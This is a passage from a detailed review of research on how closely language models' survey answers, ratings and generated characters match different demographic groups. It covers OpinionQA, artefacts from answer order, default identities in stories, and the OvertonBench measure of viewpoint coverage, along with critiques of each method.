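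Each of the 60 groups was closer to the public as a whole than any model was. Most models matched the public about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change. The base models came closest to people with lower incomes, moderates, Protestants and Catholics. OpenAI's models trained on human feedback were closest to liberal, well-educated and wealthy people, though AI21's equivalent behaved much like a base model. Some groups matched poorly with every model, including people over 65, Mormons, widowed people and people who often attend religious services.

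Human feedback made the overall match worse. The most heavily trained model, text-davinci-003, typically put more than 99 percent of its probability on a single option, including about that much on approval of Joe Biden. Its answers resembled the most common opinion among liberals and moderates but did not reflect the disagreement within those groups. The formula for preference training predicts this sharpening. On religion, however, the model's answers were closer to those of conservatives.

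Santurkar and colleagues suggest OpenAI's raters as a possible cause. OpenAI's published account of its method describes raters who were mostly young and had college degrees, and almost none were over 65. The researchers do not conclude that the raters are the cause, because the data behind OpenAI's commercial models is not public.

### What a model that answers at random would score

The main objection to these results is that they may reflect the multiple-choice format more than anyone's opinions. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) gave 43 models 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey. One question asks whether a person has given birth in the past 12 months. In their illustration, a model offered "A. Yes" and "B. No" puts a probability of 0.82 on A and 0.11 on B. With the two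 answers swapped, it puts 0.80 on A and 0.15 on B. The model favors A in either order, and averaging over both orders gives "yes" a probability of about 52 percent.

All 43 models had a substantial bias linked to the letter A. Once the researchers averaged over different orders of the answer choices, the base models' answers became almost uniform, whatever the question. Tuned models varied more from question to question but were still closer to a uniform spread than to the US population. Even GPT-4, which came closest to the census, was closer to a uniform spread on 19 of the 25 questions.

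A model that answers at random still gets a representativeness score, and the score is higher for some groups than for others. On a question with four options, random answers score 0.83 against a group whose answers split 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, but 0.63 against a group whose answers split 70, 20, 10 and 0 percent. A researcher could conclude that the model represents the first group much better, although its answers contain no information about either group.

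This could explain much of what OpinionQA found. In the same Pew polls, people with low incomes, moderates, Protestants and Catholics give the most evenly divided answers in their categories, while people over 65 and the widowed give the least evenly divided. Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with the options in a different order, but reordering does not help if the score is biased towards evenly divided groups.

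Random answering cannot explain why a model puts 99 percent of its probability on one option. But Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspect that the apparent shift towards liberal, educated and wealthy people may also be an artefact of the order in which options are listed. For three tuned Llama models, a group's score did not at first track how evenly its members' answers were split, but it did once results were averaged over option orders. OpinionQA's list of poorly matched groups is therefore weak evidence that those groups are missing from the training text or from the pool of raters.

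The probability a tuned model assigns to an answer letter is also an unreliable guide to what it writes. *My Answer is C* (2024) compares the two and concludes that the letter probabilities "heavily" misrepresent the written answer, a particular concern on sensitive topics, where models often refuse to answer. *Look at the Text* (2024) adds that written answers are more stable than letter probabilities when the wording or order of a question changes.

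Even when researchers score a model's written answers, the result depends on how they get those answers. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) tested models on the World Values Survey in three languages and five countries. The measured match with people's values could be too high or too low, depending on whether the model reasoned before answering and whether it always gave its most likely answer. Libovický recommends letting the model reason first, sampling dozens of answers to each question and using more than one measure of distance. Survey answers are still much shorter than ordinary replies, and none of these studies rates full-length answers.

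### Ratings of the same texts

Better evidence comes from tasks in which different groups judged the same texts. Occhipinti and colleagues compared the judgments of 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download, with those of human raters on the offensiveness of Reddit comments, the politeness of workplace emails and the intimacy of tweets. In the data, 971 people gave 43,402 ratings to 7,210 texts. All but one of the models came in pairs of a base model and its instruction-tuned version, so the researchers could measure the effect of tuning.

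When the prompt specified no identity, the models' answers were generally closest to those of White raters and raters with a college degree. Scores against White raters were higher than scores against Black raters by an average of 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for instruction-tuned models. On a five-point scale, 0.089 is equivalent to moving just over a third of the answers by one step, and 0.047 to moving just under a fifth. The models showed no gender default, as scores against men and women differed by less than 0.01 on average. Base models were generally closest to the oldest raters, while most instruction-tuned models were closest to the youngest.

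The pattern for race was more consistent across tasks than the pattern for education. All 12 tuned models matched White raters more closely than Black raters on politeness and intimacy, and 9 of the 12 did so on offensiveness. All 12 matched college-educated raters most closely on politeness, but on offensiveness 9 of the 12 most closely matched raters with no more than a high-school education. "White and college-educated" therefore summarizes results from three tasks, and the group a model matches best can change with the task.

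Unequal numbers of raters can produce such gaps by themselves. Suppose half of a group would choose B and half C, and a model predicts exactly that. The model scores 1 when compared with a large sample of the group, but 0.875 when compared with a single rater, who has to choose B or C. That 0.125 difference is larger than the gap between White and Black raters, and many texts had only one Black or Asian rater.

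Occhipinti and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with one randomly chosen rating per group for each text. In a separate check, they ignored the spread and tested only whether a model's most likely option was also the group's most common rating. Under both controls, the base models' gaps mostly shrank and a few reversed, but every tuned model remained closer to White raters across the three tasks combined. The researchers therefore trust the order of the groups in tuned models but not the size of the gaps.

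They also checked for a bias towards particular letters and found that the models' choices followed the human ratings more than the order of the options. But they never changed the order or compared the probabilities with written answers. Two earlier studies partly address these limitations because they used the ratings that models wrote out.

Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024), in *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, compared GPT-4o's and Claude's ratings of offensiveness and politeness with those of human raters. Both models' ratings were further from those of Black raters than from those of White raters, by about 0.2 points for offensiveness and 0.15 for politeness on a five-point scale. The researchers found no effect of gender. For offensiveness, the distance also grew by about 0.01 points with each year of a rater's age, or roughly 0.4 points over forty years.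 For politeness, the models' ratings were furthest from those of people who had not finished high school.

Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs*, tested GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash on five datasets with almost 220,000 ratings of offensive or hateful text. The only demographic difference found in all five was that the models' ratings matched those of Black raters less closely than those of White raters. For GPT-4o mini, the correlation with Black raters was 0.05 to 0.25 lower, depending on the dataset. Other differences varied across datasets. For example, the models' ratings matched women's more closely in four datasets and men's more closely in the fifth.

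Demographics explain little of the disagreement between models and people. When Alipour and colleagues predicted agreement from gender, ethnicity and dataset alone, the fit was 0.015, where 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.213 when they added how divisive each text was, how readily each rater took offence, and how far raters from the same group agreed. The difference between Black and White raters remained after they added these factors. Schäfer and colleagues also describe the demographic effects as small compared with the full scale.

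All three studies use the POPQUORN dataset, so they do not confirm the result independently. Alipour and colleagues also use four other datasets, which makes it unlikely that the result is peculiar to one set of raters. The lower match with Black raters is the best-supported finding about default judgments in this literature, though it does little to predict how a model will judge any one comment.

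### Naming a group can make the match worse

Telling a model to answer as a Black rater does not always correct a default that is closer to White raters. Occhipinti and colleagues added a profile to the prompt, with details such as a rater's race, age, gender or education. For base models, naming a group improved the match with every group on average. For tuned models, it improved the match with White raters and with men, but moved the answers away from Black, Asian and female raters. The largest losses were on offensiveness, where the score fell by 0.074 for Black raters and by 0.087 for Black women.

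The table shows why for the tuned models' offensiveness ratings, which run from 0 to 1. A faithful profile would produce the same number in both columns.

| Group | How its raters differ from the average rater | How naming the group moves tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |

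Black raters found the comments more offensive than the average rater did, but models given the profile exaggerated the difference by about half. Women's ratings were almost the same as everyone else's, but the models still treated women as more easily offended. On this task, the more a profile raised a model's ratings, the less closely they matched the human ratings, with a correlation of −0.93.

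A model's ratings can move closer to a group's even when the model has not captured the group's view. Asian raters found the emails less polite than the average rater did, but giving the models an Asian profile made them rate the emails as more polite. This still brought the models' ratings closer to those of Asian raters, because the models had initially rated all the emails too low.

In other tests, a named identity has hardly any effect. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) reports that replacing the whole stated identity on Pew survey questions moved a model's answers by less than 2 percent of their error, and that racial attributes had the weakest and least reliable influence. Neither result shows what happens when users mention who they are while asking for help, which is different from assigning the model a rater profile.

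### Before tuning or after

After the controls are applied, tuned models still match White raters' judgments more closely, while most of the base models' racial gap turns out to reflect the number of raters. The uncontrolled gaps, 0.089 in base models and 0.047 in tuned ones, are therefore poor evidence that the racial default comes from the training text and that tuning roughly halves it.

This does not prove that tuning creates the default. Base models spread their probability almost evenly over the five options, scoring 0.919 on a scale where 1 is completely even, compared with 0.274 for tuned models. This nearly even spread can hide a leaning that was already in the training text and that tuning only makes visible. The effect of profiles is better evidence that tuning changes something. When given profiles, the same families of models moved towards every group before tuning, but away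 from several groups after it. Occhipinti and colleagues therefore describe tuning as a possible source of the unequal effect.

The lettered answer format may also partly explain flat answers. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, removed the options and let models answer in their own words, as if in an interview. Another model then sorted each reply into the poll's categories. They tested three pairs of base and tuned models on 59 economic questions from a Pew poll. One condition gave the models no identity, and the other six gave them a political, religious or income group.

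Base models came closer than tuned models to the human answers in every condition. For Qwen3-14B, on average 26 percent of the base model's answers would have had to change category to match people's, compared with 46 percent for the tuned version. For random answers, the figure would have been 27 percent, so the base model barely beat chance on this measure. It did better on a measure that, like the earth mover's distance, counts how far each answer would have to move. The tuned model was worse than chance on both measures.

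Tuned models kept producing similar replies, even at a high temperature. In the comparison of book reviews, most of the variety also disappeared after the base stage. Tuned models exaggerated the differences between groups to about twice their true size, whereas base models shrank them to about 70 percent.

The tuned models still retained information about other views. When Grief-Albert and colleagues asked models to estimate what percentage of people would choose each option, the tuned versions were generally more accurate than the base versions. Claude Opus 4.6, which they tested only on this task, misplaced about 14 percent of the answers on average. A tuned model can apparently estimate how common a minority opinion is and still almost never express it when asked for an answer. The study covers only economic opinions that Pew collected in 2019, and it could not compare tuned and base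 versions of the largest commercial models because their developers do not release the base versions.

### Religious opinion in Asia

Most of this work uses American respondents and English prompts. *Mind the Gap* (Shankar, S P and colleagues, 2026) applied OpinionQA's method to three Pew surveys of religion and social attitudes in 12 Asian countries and territories. Human translators put the questions into local languages because Pew publishes them only in English. The models were GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and smaller open models from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families.

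GPT-4o mini scored 0.952 for representativeness on non-religious questions and 0.902 on questions that mention religion. Gemini scored 0.946 and 0.899. Shankar and colleagues conclude that models generally represent public opinion well but consistently fail on religion.

Their more detailed figures show a gap between politics and religion on one measure, but they don't show that religion is the worst-represented subject. GPT-4o mini scored lower on demographic questions (0.888) than on religious ones, and Gemini scored slightly lower on a mixed category of other questions (0.895). The higher scores given for non-religious questions are identical to those for questions about government and politics. Two other distance measures hardly changed on religious questions, and for Gemini both showed a slightly better match.

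Asking in the local language helped on one measure but not on another. The table gives the distance between models' and people's answers for three examples, from 0 (identical) to 1 (the greatest possible difference).

| Model, place and local language | Jensen–Shannon divergence, English to local | Hellinger distance, English to local |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, Sri Lanka, Sinhala | 0.47 to 0.32 | 0.49 to 0.47 |
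| Llama 3.2, Taiwan, Chinese | 0.88 to 0.81 | 0.86 to 0.86 |
| Mistral 7B, South Korea, Korean | 0.53 to 0.48 | 0.48 to 0.48 |

Both measures compare the same two distributions of answers, so a real improvement should normally appear in both. Llama's answers for Taiwan remained far from public opinion in either language. Shankar and colleagues also write that local languages widened the gaps in some cases, which is hard to reconcile with their claim of consistent improvement. Switching languages may bring out some local knowledge, but it does not reliably correct the model's answers.

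To study minority faiths, researchers used IndiBias, a test in which a model decides which of two scenarios about Indian religious groups is more plausible. They converted GPT-4o mini's choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players, and compared each group's ratings in negative and positive scenarios. Ratings were higher in negative scenarios for Shia Muslims (by 28.9 points), Sunni Muslims (23.3), Jains (16.8) and Parsis (16.5). They were higher in positive scenarios for Hindus (13.0), but also for Sikhs (9.3) and Christians (5.0), who are also minorities in India, so the model did not simply favour the majority. The differences are modest, since a 29-point lead on the usual chess scale corresponds to winning about 54 percent of the time.

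### Good averages that hide the groups

A model can score above 0.9 for matching a population's overall answers and still be wrong about the groups within it. If women are mostly for a policy and men mostly against it, a model that reverses the two can produce the correct total. In *Population Fidelity*, da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026) designed a test for such errors. They had models answer questions about happiness, politics, religious attendance and trust for more than 600 groups, defined by country, sex, age, education and other traits. The models included GPT-5.6 Terra, a recent commercial system from OpenAI.

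The median score for matching each group's answers was about 0.83, the same as random answers earned in the invented example above. A second score measured whether the groups that differ most in the survey also differ most in the model's answers. Its median was about 0.06, where 1 is perfect correspondence and 0 is none. Some models produced differences between groups as large as the real ones but assigned them to the wrong groups. A model can therefore have a respectable average score and still misrepresent how groups differ. All the prompts named a profile, so these scores describe how well models imitate groups rather than what they say by default.

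A model can also match a group's answers to each question without reproducing which opinions go together. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of making a small model answer for a given group on 193 questions from the World Values Survey. Training the model on Reddit posts by members of the group matched the answers to individual questions better. Naming the group in the prompt reproduced the correlations between answers slightly better, but neither method came close to the correlations in the human answers. Libovický proposes a measure for the same problem.

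Suppose half of a population supports each of two policies. The representativeness score does not distinguish between a population where the same half supports both policies and one where nobody supports both.

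## Who appears in generated text when no identity is specified

A prompt such as "write a story about a doctor" does not specify the doctor's identity, so the model fills it in. Researchers use such prompts to find out which identities a model produces by default. They request the same kind of story or profile hundreds or thousands of times, record each character's gender, race and other traits, and compare the totals with a real population.

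Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024), in *Laissez-Faire Harms*, make the comparison with a representation ratio:

representation ratio = group's share of the characters / group's share of the population

A ratio of 1 means the group appears in proportion to its size. In stories about relationships by Google's PaLM 2, for example, 84.1 percent of the characters were White, compared with 59.3 percent of the US population in 2021 census figures. The ratio is 84.1 / 59.3, or about 1.42.

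The ratio makes a large group's overrepresentation look small. A group that makes up 59.3 percent of a population cannot have a ratio above 1.69, even if it accounts for every character. People who were not White made up 40.7 percent of the population but only 15.9 percent of PaLM 2's characters, a ratio of 0.39.

### Half a million stories from 2023

Shieh and colleagues collected 500,000 short texts between August and November 2023 from ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2. Newer models have since replaced all five. They wrote 100 prompts about school, work and relationships, and collected 1,000 responses to each one from every model. Half of the prompts were neutral, such as a request for a story about an American student who excels in science. The other half put two people in unequal positions, such as a star student who mentors a struggling one.

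In the neutral stories, between 71 and 84 percent of the characters were White, depending on the model and the topic. No other racial group reached more than 13.2 percent. The median ratio for White characters was between 1.25 and 1.34. For the other groups it ranged from 0.22 for Middle Eastern and North African characters to 0.66 for Pacific Islanders, both in stories about work. Women appeared slightly more often than their share of the population would predict (1.07), and non-binary people appeared about a tenth as often as theirs would predict (0.10). Fewer than 3 percent of the love stories were about anyone other than a man and a woman. Every prompt contained the word "American", which models may associate with White people, so the results might have been different without it.

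Minority characters became much more common when the prompt called for someone who needed help. The table includes six names from the stories about school.

| Name | Group most people with the name belong to | Neutral stories | As the star student | As the struggling student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah | White | 11,699 | 10,925 | 5,939 |
| John | White | 5,915 | 5,239 | 3,005 |
| Maria | Hispanic | 550 | 364 | 13,580 |
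| Juan | Hispanic | 8 | 12 | 2,213 |
| Jamal | Black | 9 | 40 | 211 |
| Ahmed | Middle Eastern or North African | 0 | 0 | 134 |

In the stories with unequal roles, Maria appears more often than John, so counting characters without considering their roles would not reveal any omission. In one story by Claude 2.0, Maria, who has just moved from Mexico, falls behind in Spanish class until John tutors her, even though Spanish is her first language.

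A few names did not fit this pattern. PaLM 2 often made a character called Amari, a mostly Black name, the star student. Some of the ratios that Shieh and colleagues report also depend on very few stories. According to their published abstract, Claude made Juan the struggling student 1,380 times and the star student once. A second story with Juan as the star would have halved that ratio, though he would still have been the struggling student far more often.

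### What a first name can show

About nine in ten of the texts identified characters by first name only, so Shieh and colleagues inferred race from the names. They used the records of 27 million Florida voters, which include self-reported race. Of the voters called Sarah, 74.9 percent are White, so they counted each Sarah in a story as 0.749 of a White character and divided the remainder among other groups. The voter records have no separate category for Middle Eastern people or Pacific Islanders, so for these groups the researchers used the names of people on Wikipedia.

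Splitting names in this way works for large groups of real people, but it can make a model that repeats a few names look more varied than it is. If a model called every character Sarah, the method would count a quarter of them as not White. Stories containing only Sarahs and Johns would score between 75 and 88 percent White, which is close to what the five models scored. The method also cannot identify a character called Sarah as Black, even if the rest of the text shows that she is. Shieh and colleagues defend the method by arguing that people read racial signals into names, which is reasonable for measuring a reader's first impression.

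Repetition is common in generated fiction. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) examined 20,000 stories and found some combination of the name Elias, a lighthouse or the job of keeper in two thirds of them. It extracted only 71 first names from all the stories. When so few names recur so often, how a researcher classifies one of them can noticeably change the result.

### Newer models, opposite skews

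Researchers can avoid guessing race from names by asking models for profiles that include a field for race. Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating the Modal Worker*, had GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium write more than 1.5 million profiles of US workers in 41 occupations, and compared them with government labour statistics. On average, the models under-represented White workers by 31 percentage points and Black workers by 9. They over-represented Hispanic workers by 17 points and Asian workers by 12.

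White people were heavily over-represented in the 2023 stories but are under-represented here. The models, prompts and method of determining race all changed between the two studies, so it is unclear which change reversed the result.

Part of the White shortfall probably comes from labelling. US labour statistics record Hispanic origin separately from race, so a White Hispanic cook counts in both groups. The models gave fewer than 1 percent of their workers more than one label, so their Hispanic cooks almost never count as White. Van der Linden and colleagues calculate that a third of real cooks would have two labels. Most of these cooks are probably Hispanic people who also stated a race, although the researchers interpret the missing double labels as near-complete erasure of mixed-race people. The shortfall in Black workers is harder to explain away. It is also more serious than its size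 suggests, because a loss of 9 percentage points removes a small group almost entirely from many occupations.

The profiles also varied far less than real workers do. In the typical occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral made every worker the same gender, and GPT-4 nearly did. Gemini varied race about as much as the real workforce does, but made 99.9 percent of housekeepers Hispanic.

*The Personality Trap* (Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) found even odder combinations in whole invented populations. The researchers gave five models 826 sets of answers to a personality questionnaire and asked them to describe a person who fitted each set, including the person's gender, race, religion and sexual orientation. The table shows the percentage of these invented people in four groups.

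| Model | White | Women | Non-binary | LGBTQ+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99 | 26 | 29 | 30 |
| GPT-3.5 | 89 | 91 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62 | 88 | 3 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99 | 22 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4o's characters were almost entirely White and nearly a third were non-binary, a mix that doesn't match any country's population. Of Claude's characters, 35 percent were Asian. No more than about 1 percent of any model's characters were Black, and none were Muslim or Jewish. Almost none of the characters from GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Claude were conservative, compared with a third or more of those from the Llama models.

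The last two columns are nearly identical for every model, which suggests that the non-binary and LGBTQ+ characters are mostly the same people. If so, nearly all of GPT-4o's male and female characters were heterosexual, and the model leaves out gay men and lesbians even though it greatly over-represents LGBTQ+ people as a whole.

Amidei and colleagues then changed the questionnaire answers to give the highest possible score for psychoticism, a trait associated with aggression and antisocial behaviour. The non-binary share rose to 89 percent for GPT-4o and 97 percent for Claude. The researchers know of no evidence linking the trait to LGBTQ+ identity. They worry that the models treat these identities as a sign of disorder, so over-representation does not necessarily favour the group.

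These personas are not strictly defaults, because a personality profile can itself suggest an identity. GPT-4o also simulated the original questionnaire answers, so no real people were involved.

Image generators also share a racial default but differ in their gender defaults. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, requested 3,200 photorealistic pictures of "a person", "someone" and two similar phrases. Face-analysis software classified 96 percent of the people as White. It classified 94 percent of those from Google's model as women and 71 percent of those from OpenAI's as men. Wording strongly affected the results from OpenAI's model, which drew men 99 percent of the time for "a human being" but 28 percent of the time for "someone".

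### More women, in the expected order

Women are the most clearly over-represented group in generated stories. For *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) had ten models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, each write 75 story openings about a worker in each of 106 occupations. They inferred gender from the main character's name, a method that agreed with hand labels 98.8 percent of the time. Women typically made up between 65 and more than 80 percent of a model's main characters. At least 80 percent of the main characters were women in 35 occupations and men in only 5.

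The order of the occupations still followed stereotypes. Chen and colleagues ranked the jobs by the share of men in the stories, and compared the ranking with labour statistics and with people's ratings of how male or female each job seems. All ten models' rankings were closer to the ratings than to the statistics. For Gemma 2 27B, the rank correlation was 0.72 with the ratings and 0.62 with the statistics, and for GPT-4o it was 0.57 and 0.54. The statistics combine some jobs that people rated separately, such as writer and author, which may explain part of the difference.

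Generated text can overrepresent women and still preserve stereotypes about which jobs they do. Suppose women hold 10, 50 and 90 percent of three jobs, and a model's text raises these shares to 40, 85 and 99 percent. Every job now has a larger share of women, but the jobs still rank in the same order by that share.

Van der Linden and colleagues found a similar surplus of women in some mostly male jobs. Women are 23 percent of US chefs, but between 59 and 100 percent of the chefs in the four models' profiles. Gemini made 85 percent of software developers women, compared with 20 percent in reality. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025), however, found only about 2 percent more women than men in stories about 25 occupations. Two models from the same company can also lean in opposite directions. In the *StereoTales* collection, about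 60 percent of GPT-5.4's main characters are women, while about 60 percent of GPT-5 Mini's are men.

Chen and colleagues suspect that the surplus comes from tuning, perhaps because developers tried to correct an older bias. They cite GPT-2 XL, a model from before such tuning was common, which made 82 percent of its characters men. This is weak evidence because GPT-2 XL is also much smaller and was trained on different text. Comparing the same model before and after tuning would be a better test.

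Still, preference training could easily overshoot. Suppose a model writes male and female engineers equally often before training, and 60 percent of raters prefer the stories about women. Under the training formula with β = 0.1, 98 percent of the engineers would then be women. Developers who intend only to add some women to a male profession may end up replacing one uniform default with another.

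### The nurse and his partner

A default can also affect what a model writes once a character departs from it. In *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, Rios-Sialer (2026) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a short, realistic love story about a nurse. In some conditions, Rios-Sialer supplied an opening for Claude to continue, and two of these openings fixed the nurse's gender. Each condition produced 201 stories, and three other models judged the nurse's gender and the kind of couple. The table gives their average scores as percentages. The two gender columns and the two couple columns can each add up to less than 100, presumably because some stories left these details unclear.

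| How the story begins | Nurse is a woman | Nurse is a man | Man and woman | Same-sex couple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No words supplied | 73 | 2 | 99 | 0 |
| "At the altar, the nurse and" | 92 | 2 | 95 | 3 |
| The same, then "her partner" | 99 | 1 | 99 | 1 |
| The same, then "his partner" | 12 | 87 | 68 | 20 |

When a prompt doesn't specify a nurse's identity, Claude writes about a woman, usually named Sarah, who is in love with a man. Changing "her" to "his" in the prompt raises the share of same-sex couples from 1 to 20 percent. The word "partner" can't explain this increase alone, since it appears in both versions. Claude seems to associate male nurses with gay relationships, but not female nurses with lesbian ones.

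Even when a story opened with "the nurse and his partner", Claude sometimes gave the nursing job not to the man but to the woman he was marrying. The experiment covers one occupation and one older model, so it shows that such an association can exist but not how common it is.

### Different stereotypes in different languages

*StereoTales* looks for such associations on a much larger scale, using 650,000 stories from 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, in ten languages. Each prompt fixes one attribute of the main character, such as a low income, and leaves the model to supply the rest. The researchers calculate the "lift" of each trait, which is its share among characters with the attribute divided by its share among all characters. Lift is a representation ratio that uses the model's own stories as the population, so it needs no census data, but it cannot detect a group that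 a model leaves out to the same degree whatever the attribute.

The study kept associations that were unlikely to be due to chance and had a lift of at least 2, meaning the traits appeared together at least twice as often as expected if they were unrelated. In Britain, 247 people rated whether these associations reinforced a harmful stereotype. Each of the 23 models produced between 20 and 45 harmful associations. All of them gave non-binary characters jobs in the arts far more often than they did other characters, and 12 made characters in business, finance or law disproportionately Jewish.

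When a model wrote stories in ten languages, about half of the harmful associations appeared in only one or two languages. Stories in English tended to portray Latin American immigrants as having little education. Stories that described rural people as illiterate were almost all in languages associated with developing countries. Other associations, such as between women and administrative jobs, appeared in every language. The raters were all in Britain and about 90 percent were White, so they may have missed stereotypes that are familiar only elsewhere.

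A language's unmarked groups mostly attracted fewer harmful associations in that language than in others, and its protected minorities attracted more. Christians were an exception, because identifying a character as Christian led to more harmful associations in the seven languages where Christianity is the unmarked religion. The researchers think the label makes models write about a particular kind of Christian, who in English is often a working-class immigrant from Latin America.

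Something similar may explain why 14 models gave characters described as heterosexual unusually little education. Writers seldom mention that someone is heterosexual, so the word may not prompt a model to write the ordinary character it literally describes. This makes it hard to study an unmarked group by naming it, which is a reason to study prompts that specify no identity.

### Which population to compare with

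Whether a group is over-represented depends on the baseline. Suppose 35 percent of the software developers in a model's stories are women. Women hold 20 percent of these jobs in the United States, so they are over-represented relative to the occupation, with a ratio of 1.75. But they are under-represented relative to the whole population, which is about half women, with a ratio of 0.7.

An occupational baseline suits someone who needs a realistic sample of workers, for example to test a product. Van der Linden and colleagues treat it as a description rather than an ideal, because matching it reproduces past exclusion. For example, in the occupations they could compare, American men earned a median of $7,592 a year more than women, but the median gap was zero in the output of three of the four models. This is an error by the occupational standard, but few people would want a model to correct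 it by giving female characters lower salaries.

A census baseline instead measures whether readers see people like themselves in proportion to their share of the population, which makes more sense for fiction. But the researcher has to choose a country, and an assistant's users live in many. Equal shares avoid that choice but depend on how the researcher divides people into groups. Each group would get 25 percent of the characters with the four racial groups in the study of workers, but 14 percent with the seven in Shieh and colleagues' study.

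Counting how many men and women appear overall is not enough, whatever baseline the totals are compared with. A model could write about equal numbers of men and women while making every nurse a woman and every lorry driver a man. Researchers therefore also need to count within each occupation and role, as the stories about Maria and John show.

Even a detailed count of the identities in generated text is weak evidence about the quality of a model's advice. A profile has a field for gender or race, so the model has to specify one, whereas advice on which cancer screenings to book can be written for a particular kind of body without describing anyone. GPT-4o generates many non-binary characters, but this is not evidence that its screening advice would fit a non-binary reader.

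## Whether people find their own view or experience in the answer

In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked readers whether they found their own view in an ordinary answer. Comparing survey answers and counting characters in stories are indirect tests that don't show this. The readers' responses were collected for a test called OvertonBench, which scores answers for coverage, the measure of Overton pluralism.

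### How OvertonBench counts views

Poole-Dayan and colleagues recruited 1,208 people in the United States, matched to the population by age, gender, ethnicity and political party. They chose 60 questions from two existing collections. Fifteen concern political issues such as tariffs and the death penalty, and 45 concern values and everyday life, such as "Do you believe in God?" and "Is piracy theft?" Eight models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, answered every question.

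Each participant received three questions at random, so about 60 people received each question. They first wrote a short statement of their opinion. Next they rated how well each of the eight models' answers represented their perspective on a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 meant "mostly" and 5 meant "fully". Finally they voted "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" on at least ten statements by other participants.

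Software groups people who voted alike, tries different numbers of groups, and keeps the division that separates people best. Each group counts as one view, so the researchers don't have to list the possible views in advance, and no language model has to decide whether two differently worded opinions mean the same thing. The groups seem to reflect real disagreements, since members approved of 85 percent of the statements from their own group and 49 percent of those from other groups.

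An answer covers a view if the people in that group give it an average rating of at least 4. For one answer to one question:

coverage = number of views the answer covers / number of views people hold

A model's score is its average coverage over all the questions. This formula gives every view equal weight, however few people hold it. A second version counts people instead:

weighted coverage = share of participants whose view the answer covers

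One question was whether the government should impose stricter gun control or protect broad Second Amendment rights. Participants were grouped into six views. Suppose an answer covers the view that stricter laws would reduce violence, held by about 61 percent, and a mixed position held by about 5 percent. Its coverage is 2/6, or 0.33, but its weighted coverage, which counts each view by the share of participants who hold it, is about 0.66. OpenAI's o4-mini received these scores. None of the other seven models covered any of the six views.

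Two very different answers can get the same unweighted score. Poole-Dayan and colleagues give an example of a question about carbon emissions, with three groups of 49, 3 and 8 members. The answer from o4-mini argued for strict rules and covered only the group of 49. Llama 4 Maverick recommended a balance between growth and lower emissions, which covered only the group of 3. Both answers have an unweighted coverage of 0.33, but weighting the groups by size gives 0.82 for o4-mini and 0.05 for Llama 4 Maverick.

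### Answers often miss the largest group too

The table compares the eight models' results with two hypothetical cases. In the first, a model covers only the most common view on each question. In the second, a view counts as covered if any of the eight models covered it.

| | Coverage | Weighted coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight models | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek V3, the highest-scoring model | 0.417 | 0.530 |
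| Only the most common view on each question | 0.169 | 0.524 |
| All eight models' answers pooled | 0.687 | 0.768 |

If the models always gave the majority view, their weighted coverage would be at least 0.524. Seven of the eight scored below that, so their answers often failed to satisfy not only the smaller groups but also the largest one. Larger groups tended to give higher ratings, but the correlation was only 0.249, so group size accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in ratings.

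Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that people who share a view may still disagree about whether an answer represents it, which makes the threshold hard for a large group to reach. Arithmetic supports this explanation. If everyone, whatever their view, is equally likely to rate an answer 3 or 4, a group with one member averages 4 half the time, a group of three one time in eight, and a group of 49 practically never. A large group is less likely than a small one to reach the threshold when typical ratings are slightly below 4, and more likely when they are slightly above it.

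Many of the groups are tiny. On the question about gay conversion therapy, the published scores imply that 61 people formed 13 groups, at least 11 of which had a single member. Under the unweighted formula, satisfying one of these people adds as much to a model's score as satisfying the largest group. A "minority view" in OvertonBench is sometimes one person's rating of one answer, which is a noisy measure of how well models treat uncommon opinions. The weighted score is less sensitive to single ratings, but it gives uncommon opinions little influence.

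Using an average also departs from the study's own definition, under which an answer covers a view if most people who hold it feel represented. If six people in a group of ten rate an answer 5 and the other four rate it 1, a majority feels fully represented, but the average is 3.4 and the view counts as missing. Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested thresholds as low as 3.6 and found that the ranking of the models changed only moderately. But lowering the threshold can only raise the scores, so the score of 0.39 depends partly on the threshold the researchers chose.

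It is unclear how high a real answer could score. Even with all eight answers pooled, an average of 31 percent of the views on a question remained uncovered, and 23 percent of participants held one of those views. Perhaps no model mentioned these views. But a person might also give a 3 to an answer that describes their view fairly alongside four others, because they wanted the answer to agree with them. The rating doesn't distinguish between these cases, so it would help to ask participants separately whether an answer mentioned their view and whether it treated that view fairly.

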